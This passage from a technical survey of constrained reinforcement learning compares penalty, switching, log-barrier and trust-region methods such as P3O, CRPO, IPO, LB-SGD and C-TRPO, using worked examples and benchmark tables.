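An exact penalty gives the same solution as the constrained problem at a finite weight. Zhang and colleagues state that the hinge is exact if $\kappa$ is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier at the constrained optimum. This can be checked on the problem of maximising $\theta$ subject to $\theta \le 1$. The multiplier is 1, because raising the limit by one unit raises the best $\theta$ by one unit. The penalized problem is to maximise $\theta - \kappa\max(0,\theta-1)$.

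| $\kappa$ | Slope above the limit | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | none, $\theta$ grows for ever |
| 1 | 0 | every $\theta \ge 1$ |
| 2 | −1 | $\theta = 1$ |
| 20 | −19 | $\theta = 1$ |

Any weight above 1 gives the right answer, and no weight below 1 ever does. At exactly 1, the penalized problem has infeasible solutions as well as the right one, so the theorem needs a strict inequality. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* has the strict version, $\kappa > \lambda^*$, for a concave reward $f$, a convex cost $g$ and a limit $b$ that some point meets with room to spare. Its proof rests on the fact that the constrained optimum $x^*$ also maximises $f(x) - \lambda^*(g(x)-b)$. For any $x$ over the limit,

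$$f(x) - \kappa\,(g(x)-b) < f(x) - \lambda^*(g(x)-b) \le f(x^*),$$

so every infeasible point scores strictly less than $x^*$.

A squared penalty is not exact. Maximising $\theta - \kappa\max(0,\theta-1)^2$ gives $\theta = 1 + 1/(2\kappa)$, which violates the constraint $\theta \le 1$ for every finite $\kappa$.

The theorem's convexity assumption fails for neural networks. Suppose the task is to maximise $\theta^2$ for $\theta$ between 0 and 3, again with $\theta \le 1$. A weight of $\kappa = 2.5$ exceeds the multiplier at the limit, which is 2, but the penalized objective is still higher at $\theta = 3$, where it is 4, than at the limit, where it is 1. The weight must be above 4 for the limit to be the maximum. If $\theta$ can't go beyond 1.4 during the search, a weight of 2.5 is enough, which is one reason to combine the penalty with small updates.

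### Choosing the penalty weight

The threshold $\lambda^*$ is the reward the agent could gain per unit of extra allowed cost. Its value isn't known before solving the problem, and it depends on the units of the reward and the cost. It also changes from update to update. In the two-parameter CPO example, it rose from 0.74 when the cost was just under the limit to 2.13 when the cost was well over it, and it grows without bound as the excess approaches 0.20, the most that one step in that trust region can correct.

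A very large $\kappa$ would be safe if the algorithm knew the cost and its gradient exactly. With estimates, it causes three problems.

**Overcorrection.** With gradient steps of size 0.1 on the problem of maximising $\theta$, a penalty weight of $\kappa = 2$ makes $\theta$ alternate between 0.95 and 1.05. With $\kappa = 20$, the step after 1.05 drops $\theta$ to −0.85, and $\theta$ needs 19 steps to climb back, so its average is only 0.10. The Adam optimiser, which scales each step by recent gradient sizes, makes the drop smaller but also shortens the reward steps that follow.

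When the cost exceeds its limit, P3O's gradient is the reward gradient minus $\kappa$ times the cost gradient. If both estimates are equally noisy, $\kappa = 20$ makes the noise about 20 times larger than with the reward alone. Belouadah and colleagues list this amplification of estimation errors as a weakness of P3O.

**Bias.** The hinge penalty is computed from the estimated cost, which sometimes exceeds the limit when the true cost does not. Suppose the limit in the one-variable problem is 25 and the estimate has normally distributed error with standard deviation 2. The solution is then the cost at which $\kappa$ times the probability of an estimate over the limit equals 1, which is 25.0 for $\kappa = 2$, 21.7 for $\kappa = 20$ and 20.3 for $\kappa = 100$. With $\kappa = 1.25$, which is still above the threshold, the solution is 26.7, over the limit. *Global Optimality for Constrained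 Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) traces a related bias to the chain rule, which needs separate estimates of the constraint's value and gradient. Earlier methods avoided this bias by assuming noise-free constraints, taking extra samples or averaging over past estimates.

Zhang and colleagues find a similar trade-off in theory. Their bound on the error from using the old policy's states is $(1+\kappa m)\,\gamma\epsilon\sqrt{2\delta}/(1-\gamma)$ for $m$ limits, where $\epsilon$ is the largest average advantage of reward or cost. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the bound for one limit is 42 with $\kappa = 2$ and 294 with $\kappa = 20$.

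P3O has two ways to set the penalty weight $\kappa$. One multiplies $\kappa$ by a constant above 1 after every gradient step, up to a maximum. The other scales the advantages to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and keeps $\kappa$ fixed, at 20 in the paper's experiments. The paper reports stable learning over a wide range of $\kappa$. Tomilin and colleagues describe a different rule, in which P3O raises $\kappa$ when the policy breaks the limit.

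Scaling the advantages helps because it removes their units. The threshold for the penalty coefficient becomes $\lambda^*\sigma_C/\sigma_R$, where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_C$ are the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages. The code must then divide the excess-cost term by $\sigma_C$ too. If $\sigma_C = 0.1$ and the code does not do this, predicted savings look ten times too large, and the hinge switches off after a tenth of the correction that the policy needs.

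### What clipping leaves unbounded

Clipping does not limit how far an update moves the policy in either PPO or P3O. All ratios are 1 at the start of an update, so clipping does not affect the first gradient step. If that step raises the log-odds of an action from 0 to 2, the action's probability rises from 50% to 88% and its ratio from 1 to 1.76. If the action's advantage is positive, the clipped objective is flat at that ratio, so its gradient does not bring the policy back. Gradients from other states can also change the action's probability, because all states share the same network.

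Even a bounded ratio doesn't bound the KL divergence, as *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves. Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first action in that state. An update can leave the first probability at 0.4, raise the second to 0.5999 and cut the third to 0.0001. The sampled ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence is 1.36, over 130 times the usual limit of 0.01. According to *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022), ratios that stay between 0.5 and 2 do enforce a trust region in total variation distance, but clipping alone does not keep them in that range.

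The clipped surrogate $\mathcal L_C$ does not bound the true cost either. The maximum keeps it from falling below the unclipped surrogate, but that surrogate can underestimate the true cost. When the robot's probability of staying in a hazard rose from 0.5 to 0.65, the predicted cost was just under the limit and the true cost was above it. The hinge is then zero, so P3O does not penalize a policy that breaks the limit.

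The usual safeguard is early stopping. After each gradient step, P3O measures the average KL divergence from the old policy and ends the update if it is above 0.01. Gao and colleagues do the same, and Belouadah and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02 for their clipped methods. Three weaknesses remain:

- The check comes after the step, and the published P3O and EPO algorithms keep the parameters that failed it. Restoring the previous parameters is an easy improvement.
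- An average over states can miss a large change in a rare state, as it did for the robot that stayed in hazards.
- The check also stops updates that are lowering the cost, so a policy far over the limit may need many batches to return.

### CRPO: a switch instead of a penalty

Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, dropped the penalty weight. Each update has three steps:

1. Estimate the action values for the reward and every cost under the current policy.
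2. Use them to estimate the expected costs.
3. If every estimated cost is at most $d+\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small tolerance, take one step to raise the reward. Otherwise choose any cost that is over its limit by more than $\eta$ and take one step to lower it.

CRPO can use any standard policy update for its steps, including TRPO and PPO. The switch responds immediately to a violation, whereas a Lagrange multiplier has to build up first. In the first section's toy model, each reward step raises the cost by 10. If each cost step lowers it by 10, CRPO alternates between costs of 25 and 35, whereas the cost peaked at 66 under the Lagrangian method. Smaller steps would reduce the overshoot further.

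The drawback is that a cost step ignores the reward. In the two-parameter example at zero slack, a reward step moves the parameters by (0.141, 0.141) and a cost step moves them by (−0.2, 0). The cost stays steady if 59% of the updates are reward steps. The average predicted reward gain is then 0.083 per update, compared with 0.141 for PCPO and 0.200 for CPO from the same starting point.

Estimation noise also affects the switch. If the estimated cost has a standard error of 2 and $\eta = 0.5$, a policy exactly at the limit of 25 gets a cost step about 40% of the time, and a policy with a true cost of 27 gets a reward step about 23% of the time.

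### The convergence rate and its assumptions

After $T$ updates, the shortfall in reward and the violation of each limit both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. With a finite table of $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, both are of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt T}.$$

For 100 state–action pairs and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $10^4/\sqrt T$. If we ignore the unknown constant, reaching an error of 1 takes $10^8$ updates, and the number of critic steps per update grows roughly in proportion to $T$. The rate therefore describes how the error shrinks but does not predict training time.

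For neural policies, Xu and colleagues cite a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ for the constraint violation under an earlier primal-dual (Lagrangian) method, where $T$ is the number of updates. At these rates, reducing the violation tenfold takes 10,000 times as many updates with that method, compared with 100 times as many with CRPO.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The policy is a softmax, which turns a score for each action into probabilities. The scores come from a table or from a two-layer network that trains only its first layer. The network adds an error that shrinks as its width to the power −1/8, so halving that error takes a network 256 times as wide.
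- The updates are natural policy gradient steps, in the direction $H^{-1}g$ that TRPO also uses. The proof does not cover PPO.
- The critic is accurate. In the network case, the true action values must also belong to a class of functions that very wide networks of this type can represent.
- The tolerance $\eta$ is of the same order as the final error, so it shrinks as $T$ grows.

CRPO returns a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost test during training, and its guarantees hold on average over this draw. They do not cover the last policy or the policies that failed the test, so CRPO does not guarantee safety during training.

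Xu and colleagues tested CRPO with TRPO steps on two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two cost limits. With $\eta = 0.5$, CRPO kept the costs close to their limits, while a tuned Lagrangian baseline was often too strict or too lax. These tasks are much simpler than the robot tasks in the P3O paper.

### Settings and signs of trouble

| Setting | Published value | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
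|---|---|---|---|
| P3O penalty weight $\kappa$ | 20, with scaled advantages | The hinge is active in nearly every update and the cost settles above the limit | The cost stays well below the limit, or drops sharply after each violation |
| Clip range $\epsilon$ | 0.2 | Most ratios reach the edge of the range and reward rises slowly | Early stopping ends most updates |
| KL threshold for early stopping | 0.01–0.02 | Updates end after a few gradient steps | The next batch costs more than the surrogate predicted |
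| CRPO tolerance $\eta$ | 0.5 | Few policies pass the cost test | The cost settles near $d+\eta$ instead of $d$ |

### Later penalties

Gao and colleagues call their method exterior penalty policy optimization (EPO). They criticise the P3O hinge for being too weak when the violation is large and for its kink at the limit, where the gradient jumps. Their penalty on a predicted violation $F$ is

$$\frac1\mu\big(\alpha F + (1-\alpha)F^2\big) \quad\text{for } F>0,$$

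with $\alpha = 1$ for small violations, 0.5 for medium ones and 0 for large ones. At a scaled violation of 2, the penalty is 4 instead of 2 and its slope is also 4 instead of 1. Training lowers $\mu$ step by step. With $\alpha = 1$ the penalty is exact when $1/\mu$ exceeds the largest multiplier, which is the P3O theorem with the strict inequality.

The implemented version replaces the hinge with $\log(1+e^F)$ to remove the kink, and multiplies the penalty by $e^F$, which it treats as a constant in the gradient. This also penalises feasible policies. On the problem of maximising $\theta$ subject to $\theta \le 1$, with $\alpha = 1$, the policy settles at the limit for $1/\mu = 2$, 1.39 below it for $1/\mu = 20$, and 2.61 below it for $1/\mu = 200$. Lowering $\mu$ therefore makes the policy more cautious than necessary.

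Benchmark results are consistent with this. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, EPO finished with a cost between 11 and 14 in four of the five running tasks, where the limit was 25. Gao and colleagues found training steadier with the smooth function than with the hinge, but they tested this on only one task, and their main comparisons used only three seeds.

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces a penalty that rewards staying below the limit. For $x<0$, where $x$ is the excess cost, the penalty function is $\alpha(e^{x/\alpha}-1)$, and $\alpha$ now sets how quickly its slope fades. In the one-variable problem, where the reward slope is 1, the policy stops $\alpha\ln\kappa$ below the limit, which is 3.0 for $\alpha = 1$ and $\kappa = 20$. A leaky hinge, which keeps a small constant slope below the limit, is simpler,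 but with a slope of 0.1 and the same $\kappa$, the incentive to lower the cost is 2 per unit. This exceeds the reward slope, so the policy moves away from the limit forever. The fading slope leaves a margin for estimation errors, but the penalty is no longer exact.

A fixed $\kappa$ also corrects the policy strongly where the cost gradient is steep and weakly where it is flat, although a flat region needs the larger parameter change. If the excess is 1, the shortest parameter change that returns to the limit has length 10 when the gradient has size 0.1 and length 0.1 when it has size 10. CSPO, a method by Belouadah and colleagues, therefore divides a squared hinge by the squared size of the cost gradient. One gradient step with step size 1 on this term alone covers a chosen fraction of the distance, 0.3 in navigation tasks and 0.85 in running tasks. A squared penalty is not exact, so CSPO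 keeps a Lagrange multiplier to hold the policy at the limit. The method also needs an accurate cost gradient, which is hard to get when costs are rare.

All of these methods except the smoothed EPO and the penalty in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) take effect only when a violation is predicted. The 2025 penalty uses a logarithmic barrier to take effect earlier, as the policy approaches the limit.

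## Adding a logarithmic barrier to the objective (IPO and its successors)

A logarithmic barrier is a term in the objective that falls without bound as the slack shrinks to zero, so it pushes the policy back harder as the policy nears the limit. The idea comes from interior-point methods, which solve constrained problems by moving only through points that satisfy the constraints.

### How an interior-point method works

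A hard limit is equivalent to a penalty that is zero while the policy is feasible and infinite otherwise. An optimiser can't use such a penalty directly, because its gradient is zero everywhere inside the limit and gives no warning of the jump. An interior-point method replaces it with a smooth approximation. To maximise $f(\theta)$ while the slack $z(\theta)$ stays positive, it solves

$$\max_\theta\ f(\theta) + \frac1t\log z(\theta),$$

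where $t>0$ sets how closely the logarithm imitates the hard limit. At $t = 20$, the barrier subtracts 0.12 from the objective at a slack of 0.1 and 0.35 at a slack of 0.001. At $t = 50$, it subtracts only 0.05 and 0.14.

In the earlier one-variable problem of maximising $\theta$ subject to $\theta\le1$, the slack is $1-\theta$. The derivative of the barrier objective $\theta+\frac1t\log(1-\theta)$ is zero when $t(1-\theta)=1$, so its maximiser is $\theta=1-1/t$.

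| $t$ | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The classical method starts with a small $t$, solves the problem, raises $t$ and continues from the previous solution. Starting with a large $t$ is harder because the barrier bends sharply near the limit. In this example, its curvature at the solution equals $t$, so gradient descent with a fixed step size converges only if that step size is below $2/t$, which is 0.1 at $t=20$ and 0.04 at $t=50$.

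### The IPO objective and the m/t gap

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, add this barrier to the clipped PPO objective. With $m$ cost limits, interior-point policy optimization (IPO) maximises

$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^m \frac1t\log\big(d_i - J_{C_i}(\pi_\theta)\big).$$

The update needs only gradients, and each additional constraint adds one logarithmic term to the objective. Implementations estimate the new policy's cost with the cost surrogate. Unlike the classical barrier method, IPO keeps $t$ fixed during training.

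The barrier makes the policy stop short of the best feasible one, and Liu and colleagues bound the loss by $m/t$. The argument has four steps, with $f$ for the clipped reward, $z_i$ for the slack of limit $i$ and $\theta^*$ for the barrier solution:

1. The gradient of the barrier objective is zero at $\theta^*$, so $\nabla f = \sum_i \frac{1}{t z_i}\nabla J_{C_i}$.
2. With $\lambda_i = 1/(t z_i)$, this is also the condition for $\theta^*$ to maximise the Lagrangian $f - \sum_i\lambda_i(J_{C_i}-d_i)$.
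3. The value of the Lagrangian at $\theta^*$ is $f(\theta^*) + \sum_i\lambda_i z_i = f(\theta^*) + m/t$, because each product $\lambda_i z_i$ equals $1/t$.
4. For any non-negative multipliers, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the constrained optimum. The reward at $\theta^*$ is therefore at most $m/t$ below that optimum.

In the one-variable example the gap is exactly $1/t$, so the bound can't be improved in general. It has three limitations, however.

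First, the theorem covers only the reward at the solution. It is stated for the IPO objective, but its proof leaves out the logarithmic term. In the example at $t=20$, the reward is 0.95 and the barrier objective is 0.80.

Second, the second step requires a concave reward and convex costs, because otherwise a zero gradient doesn't imply a maximum. In the earlier task of maximising $\theta^2$ for $\theta$ between 0 and 3, with $\theta\le1$, the barrier objective at $t=2$ is $\theta^2+\frac12\log(1-\theta)$. This falls as $\theta$ rises from 0, so the solution is $\theta=0$. Its reward is 1 below the constrained optimum, which is twice the bound.

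Third, the bound applies to the clipped surrogate in a single update, not to the return of the final policy. With scaled advantages and a KL divergence of 0.01, an update can raise the surrogate by at most about 0.14, so a gap of 0.05 is about a third of the largest possible gain.

The remaining slack depends on the units of reward and cost. The policy stops at a slack of about $1/(t\lambda^*)$, where $\lambda^*$ is the Lagrange multiplier at the constrained optimum. For $\lambda^*=0.1$ and $t=20$, this is 0.5. Dividing all rewards by 10 also divides $\lambda^*$ by 10, which raises the slack to 5, so with a cost limit of 25 the policy would stop at a cost of 20.

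### Why the barrier is fragile near the limit

The barrier multiplies the cost gradient by $1/(t z)$, which acts like a Lagrange multiplier that depends only on the current slack. It therefore adjusts as soon as the slack changes, without the lag of a learned multiplier.

| Slack | Weight on cost at $t=20$ | Weight on cost at $t=50$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.4 |
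| 0.02 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 20 |

The growing weight should in theory keep the policy inside the limit, but one long step can jump over the whole region where the weight is large. With $t=20$ and a fixed step size of 0.25, gradient ascent on the one-variable problem goes from 0 to 0.24, 0.47, 0.70, 0.91 and then 1.02, where the logarithm is undefined.

Noise causes the same failure even when the step is short. Suppose the true cost is 24, the limit is 25 and the estimate has normally distributed error with standard deviation 2. The estimated slack is then negative in about 31% of batches. In a further 2% it is between 0 and 0.1, which makes the weight at least ten times too large.

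When the slack $z$ is negative, its logarithm is undefined and the loss is NaN. A program that computes the weight on the cost gradient directly as $1/(tz)$ instead gets a negative weight, which rewards cost and drives the policy further over the limit. Capping the value of the barrier doesn't help, because the gradient of a capped value is zero. It is better to cap the weight and use the cap whenever the slack is negative. IPO then becomes a fixed penalty outside the limit, which brings the policy back only if the cap exceeds $\lambda^*$.

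### Experiments with IPO

Liu and colleagues compared IPO with CPO and a Lagrangian method on Point-Gather, Point-Circle and a running task with a speed limit, using ten seeds. IPO finished with more reward and less cost than CPO on all three, although CPO learned faster.

A further test on Point-Gather raised the limit from 0.1 bombs per episode to 1, which the random starting policy already met at around 0.8. IPO ended at about 0.25 bombs and CPO at about 1, and each earned nearly as much reward as its unconstrained counterpart. IPO collected fewer bombs because its barrier puts some weight on cost even when the slack is large. This helps when avoiding bombs doesn't reduce reward, but when it does, the policy loses reward by leaving part of the cost allowance unused.

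In three versions of the task, IPO also met limits on bombs and on a second kind of dangerous ball at once. It handled limits on the average cost per step as well.

A larger $t$ gave more reward and more cost but slower convergence. Because reward and cost rise together, Liu and colleagues recommend a binary search for $t$, starting at the largest possible discounted return. Each trial is a complete training run, so a search over 1,000 values could take ten runs. They found that one value of $t$ worked for a task across different cost limits. The comparison with the Lagrangian method is weaker evidence, since they attribute that method's poor result on one task to bad initial settings.

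Later results are less favourable. Belouadah and colleagues ran IPO and Lagrangian PPO on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. The table shows reward and cost averaged over the end of training, excluding the most extreme values.

| Task | IPO reward | IPO cost | PPO-Lagrangian reward | PPO-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,124 | 26.6 | 3,134 | 24.3 |
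| Humanoid | 6,270 | 30.4 | 6,415 | 25.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,826 | 23.8 | 1,841 | 24.6 |
| Hopper | 186 | 27.1 | 607 | 22.6 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 25.6 | 64 | 30.5 |
| CarButton | 1.1 | 34.7 | 0.5 | 25.8 |
| CarGoal | 27.4 | 27.1 | 27.7 | 26.8 |
| PointButton | 7.9 | 28.6 | 9.1 | 24.1 |
| PointGoal | 23.4 | 27.5 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

IPO exceeded the limit on eight of the nine tasks, compared with four for the Lagrangian method, and earned less reward than that method on seven. Some of the excesses are small, but a method that works only from inside the feasible region should not settle outside it. Noisy slack estimates and a penalty that is too weak once the policy leaves the region would both produce this pattern. The theory also assumes a feasible starting policy.

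### Choosing the step size from the slack

IPO has no rule that stops a step from crossing the limit. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) adds such a rule and obtains a safety guarantee for every point the algorithm visits. The method, log-barrier stochastic gradient descent (LB-SGD), solves general problems in which the learner sees only noisy measurements of the objective and the constraints. A common alternative, safe Bayesian optimization, fits a statistical model to all past measurements, so its computation grows with the cube of their number. The data it needs can also grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

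LB-SGD never lets an update use up more than half of the current slack. Suppose that cost changes at a rate of $b$ along the planned direction and that its curvature is at most $M$. A move of length $u$ then raises the cost by at most $bu + Mu^2/2$, which is no more than half the slack $z$ if

$$u \le \frac{z}{2b+\sqrt{Mz}}.$$

Near the limit, the safe step length is roughly $z/(2b)$, so it shrinks in proportion to the slack. With several limits, the smallest of their safe step lengths applies.

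A second rule keeps the step short enough for the barrier's gradient to remain meaningful along the way. The multiplier on the gradient may not exceed $1/M_2$, where

$$M_2 = M + \frac{10}{t}\sum_i\frac{M}{z_i} + \frac8t\sum_i\frac{b_i^2}{z_i^2}.$$

The last term grows with the inverse square of the slack, so this rule becomes the stricter one near the limit. The updates for the one-variable problem at $t=20$, with $M=0$ and $b=1$, are as follows.

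| Slack before the update | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.088 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.009 |

$\theta$ reaches 0.875 after three updates and comes within 0.01 of the solution at 0.95 after twelve. With the fixed step size of 0.25, $\theta$ covered the same distance in four updates and crossed the limit in the fifth.

*Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (2019), an earlier version of LB-SGD, limited the step using the constraint's steepest slope anywhere in the feasible region. LB-SGD uses the slope at the current point and the curvature, which usually permits longer steps. For the constraint $x^2\le1$, an outward step from $x=0.1$ may cover 0.55 instead of 0.25.

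### The assumptions and the amount of data

The guarantee depends on four assumptions about the problem:

- The feasible region has a finite size.
- The objective and constraints have bounded slope and curvature, and the algorithm knows the bounds.
- The algorithm starts from a known point with positive slack.
- Near the limits, there is always a direction that moves away from all the nearby limits at once, at no less than some minimum rate.

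The measurement noise must also have a known level $\sigma$ and no heavy tails. LB-SGD replaces the measured slack $\hat z$ with $\hat z-\sigma\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$, which is a lower bound on the true slack with probability at least $1-\delta$. Over $T$ updates with $m$ limits, every point is then feasible with probability at least $1-mT\delta$.

This margin can be large. For a 95% guarantee over 10,000 updates with one limit, $\delta$ is $5\times10^{-6}$ and the margin is $3.5\sigma$. With $\sigma=2$, the algorithm subtracts 7 from every slack estimate, so at a limit of 25 it can't take a safe step once the estimated cost passes 18. To keep updating with a slack of only 0.5, it would need about 200 times as many episodes per update.

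The next table gives the total number of measurements needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the non-convex case, the result is only a point that approximately satisfies the first-order optimality conditions.

| Problem | Updates | Measurements | Increase when $\varepsilon$ halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-convex | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $\varepsilon^{-7}$ | 128 times |
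| Convex | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | 64 times |
| Strongly convex | $\varepsilon^{-1}$ | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | 32 times |

Most of the data goes into measuring the slack. The error in the barrier gradient is proportional to $\sigma/(tz^2)$, and both $1/t$ and the final slack are of order $\varepsilon$. Estimating the gradient to accuracy $\varepsilon$ therefore requires $\sigma$ to be of order $\varepsilon^2$, which takes about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ measurements per update. If the algorithm must estimate gradients from function values alone, the totals are also multiplied by the square of the number of parameters. For the 9,000-parameter humanoid policy in the CPO experiments, that factor is 81 million.

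### A log-barrier policy gradient for CMDPs

*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) applies LB-SGD to reinforcement learning. Each update runs $n$ episodes of a fixed maximum length, estimates the returns, costs and their gradients, and takes a barrier step of the safe length. The algorithm stops if the estimated barrier gradient is small enough.

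In this setting, the bounds on slope and curvature follow from bounds on the derivatives of $\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$. If its first and second derivatives are at most $M_g$ and $M_h$, the curvature of the return and of each cost is at most $(M_g^2+M_h)/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 20,000 for $M_g=M_h=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$. At a discounted slack of 1, the first rule then limits the parameter change to 0.007, even in a direction that leaves the cost unchanged.

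The safety result requires the same kind of starting point and escape direction as before. To keep the barrier gradient equally accurate, the number of episodes $n$ must grow with the inverse fourth power of the slack, so halving the slack takes 16 times as many episodes. Without an escape direction, the policies can come exponentially close to the limit as $t$ grows, and staying safe then takes an enormous amount of data.

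For non-convex problems, Usmanova and colleagues prove only convergence to a stationary point. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that the last policy is close to optimal, under two further assumptions. The first is that the non-zero eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix stay away from zero, so that the policy keeps exploring. Gaussian policies satisfy this, but softmax policies violate it as they become deterministic. The second is that the policy class can represent the advantages well. Any error in representing them adds to the gap between the last policy and the optimal one.

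The table compares this result with those of other methods that have known rates. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ again omits logarithmic factors, and "simulator" here means one that can start from any state and action.

| Method | Samples | Guarantee for the cost limit | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD (Lagrangian) | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | Average violation of at most about $\varepsilon$ | Yes |
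| C-NPG-PDA (Lagrangian) | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | Average violation of zero | No |
| CRPO | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | Average violation of at most about $\varepsilon$ | Yes |
| RPG-PD (Lagrangian) | $\varepsilon^{-14}$ | Last policy meets the limit | Yes |
| Log-barrier policy gradient | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | Every policy meets the limit, with high probability | No |

The methods assume different policy classes, so their exponents are only roughly comparable. Individual policies can break the limit even when the average violation is zero, as long as others stay below it. The log-barrier method needs an extra factor of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ compared with C-NPG-PDA to keep every policy within the limit.

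The constants in the sample bound are much larger than the exponents suggest. For one constraint limit, the full bound contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-22}$, which is $10^{44}$ at $\gamma=0.99$, so the bound can't be used as a training budget.

Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD in a small gridworld. LB-SGD, IPO and RPG-PD all stayed safe, but IPO and RPG-PD needed manually tuned step sizes, while LB-SGD computed its own from the samples. LB-SGD found the optimal policy with fewer samples than RPG-PD and, as the theory predicts, needed more samples per update near the constraint limit.

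For a large neural network, the curvature bound is usually unknown or far too cautious, but an implementer can still apply the halving rule by checking each step against the cost surrogate. If the current cost is 21 and the limit is 25, the check accepts only steps with a predicted cost of at most 23. The surrogate can be wrong, so this gives no formal guarantee, but it guards against the jump over the barrier that a fixed step size allows.

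### Barriers that stay defined outside the limit

A smoothed barrier follows the logarithm down to a small slack $z_0$ and then continues along a simpler curve that is defined everywhere. The linear version continues along the tangent, with the constant slope $1/(tz_0)$. *Second-Order Stein Variational Dynamic Optimization* (2024), a paper on planning robot trajectories, uses a quadratic continuation because the plain barrier can't accept an infeasible trajectory. Its slope at an excess cost of $x$ is $(x+2z_0)/(tz_0^2)$. For $t=20$ and $z_0=0.02$, the weights on cost are:

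| Excess cost | Plain barrier | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.02 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | infinite | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | undefined | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 1 | undefined | 2.5 | 130 |

Outside the limit, the linear version is an exact penalty with weight $1/(tz_0)$, so that weight must exceed $\lambda^*$. Raising $z_0$ from 0.02 to 0.1 reduces the weight to 0.5, which is too low for the one-variable problem. Setting $z_0=1/t^2$ makes the weight equal to $t$, which is enough whenever $t$ exceeds $\lambda^*$. The quadratic version's weight grows with the violation, so it always becomes large enough eventually, but the policy may already be well over the limit by then. With $z_0=0.2$, it settles 0.4 above the limit. The weight also becomes very large after a serious violation, which can destabilise training.

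*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the linear version in CSAC-LB, which builds on soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC rewards randomness in the policy and also learns from data that earlier policies collected. CSAC-LB applies the barrier to the output of a cost critic. It needs neither a feasible starting policy nor pre-training, because the smoothed barrier still has a useful gradient when a newly initialised policy exceeds the limit.

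In exchange, CSAC-LB allows constraint violations during training, as it explores along the edge of the safe region to find a good final policy. It also depends on the critic's accuracy, because an error in the predicted cost shifts the point at which the barrier takes effect.

Zhang and colleagues report that CSAC-LB performed best overall among the methods they tested on several simulated control tasks, including a Safety Gym navigation task. They also trained a walking policy for a four-legged Unitree A1 robot in simulation and ran it on the real robot without further training. Of the methods tested, only CSAC-LB produced a policy that transferred successfully.

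## Building the limit into the trust region (C-TRPO and C3PO)

IPO puts its barrier in the objective, so its policy can fall short of the best feasible one by up to $m/t$. *Embedding Safety into RL* introduced constrained trust region policy optimization (C-TRPO), which keeps the plain reward surrogate as its objective and moves the barrier into the measure of distance between policies. A policy predicted to break the limit is then infinitely far away, so the trust region contains only policies predicted to be feasible.

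### A distance that depends on the slack

C-TRPO adds a second divergence, which depends only on the slack, to the KL divergence. It starts from a convex function $\phi$ and measures the gap between $\phi$ at the new slack $z'$ and the tangent of $\phi$ at the old slack $z$:

$$D_\phi(z'\|z) = \phi(z') - \phi(z) - \phi'(z)(z'-z).$$

Mathematicians call this a Bregman divergence. It is zero when the slack stays the same and positive otherwise. The combined divergence is

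$$D_C(\pi\|\pi_k) = \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k) + \beta\,D_\phi(z'\|z),$$

where the weight $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the limit shapes the trust region.

To act as a barrier, the convex function $\phi$ must have a slope that tends to $-\infty$ as the slack approaches zero. The paper gives this limit as $+\infty$, which is impossible for a convex function there. Both of the paper's candidates, $-\log x$ and $x\log x$, meet the corrected condition.

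The logarithm gives the simpler divergence. With $s = z'/z$, the ratio of new slack to old, it is

$$s - 1 - \log s.$$

The barrier term is 0.193 when an update halves the slack, whether from 10 to 5 or from 2 to 1. The permitted steps therefore shrink in proportion to the remaining slack. With $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, one update can use at most 13.5% of the slack, even if its KL divergence is zero.

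The experiments use $x\log x$ instead, because it performed better. Its divergence is $z'\log(z'/z) + z - z'$, which is 1.53 when the slack halves from 10 to 5 but only 0.31 when it halves from 2 to 1. The table gives the largest rise in predicted cost that one update may cause at $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

| Slack before the update | With $-\log x$ | With $x\log x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 0.44 |
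| 1 | 0.135 | 0.138 |
| 0.1 | 0.0135 | 0.041 |
| 0.01 | 0.0013 | almost 0.01 |

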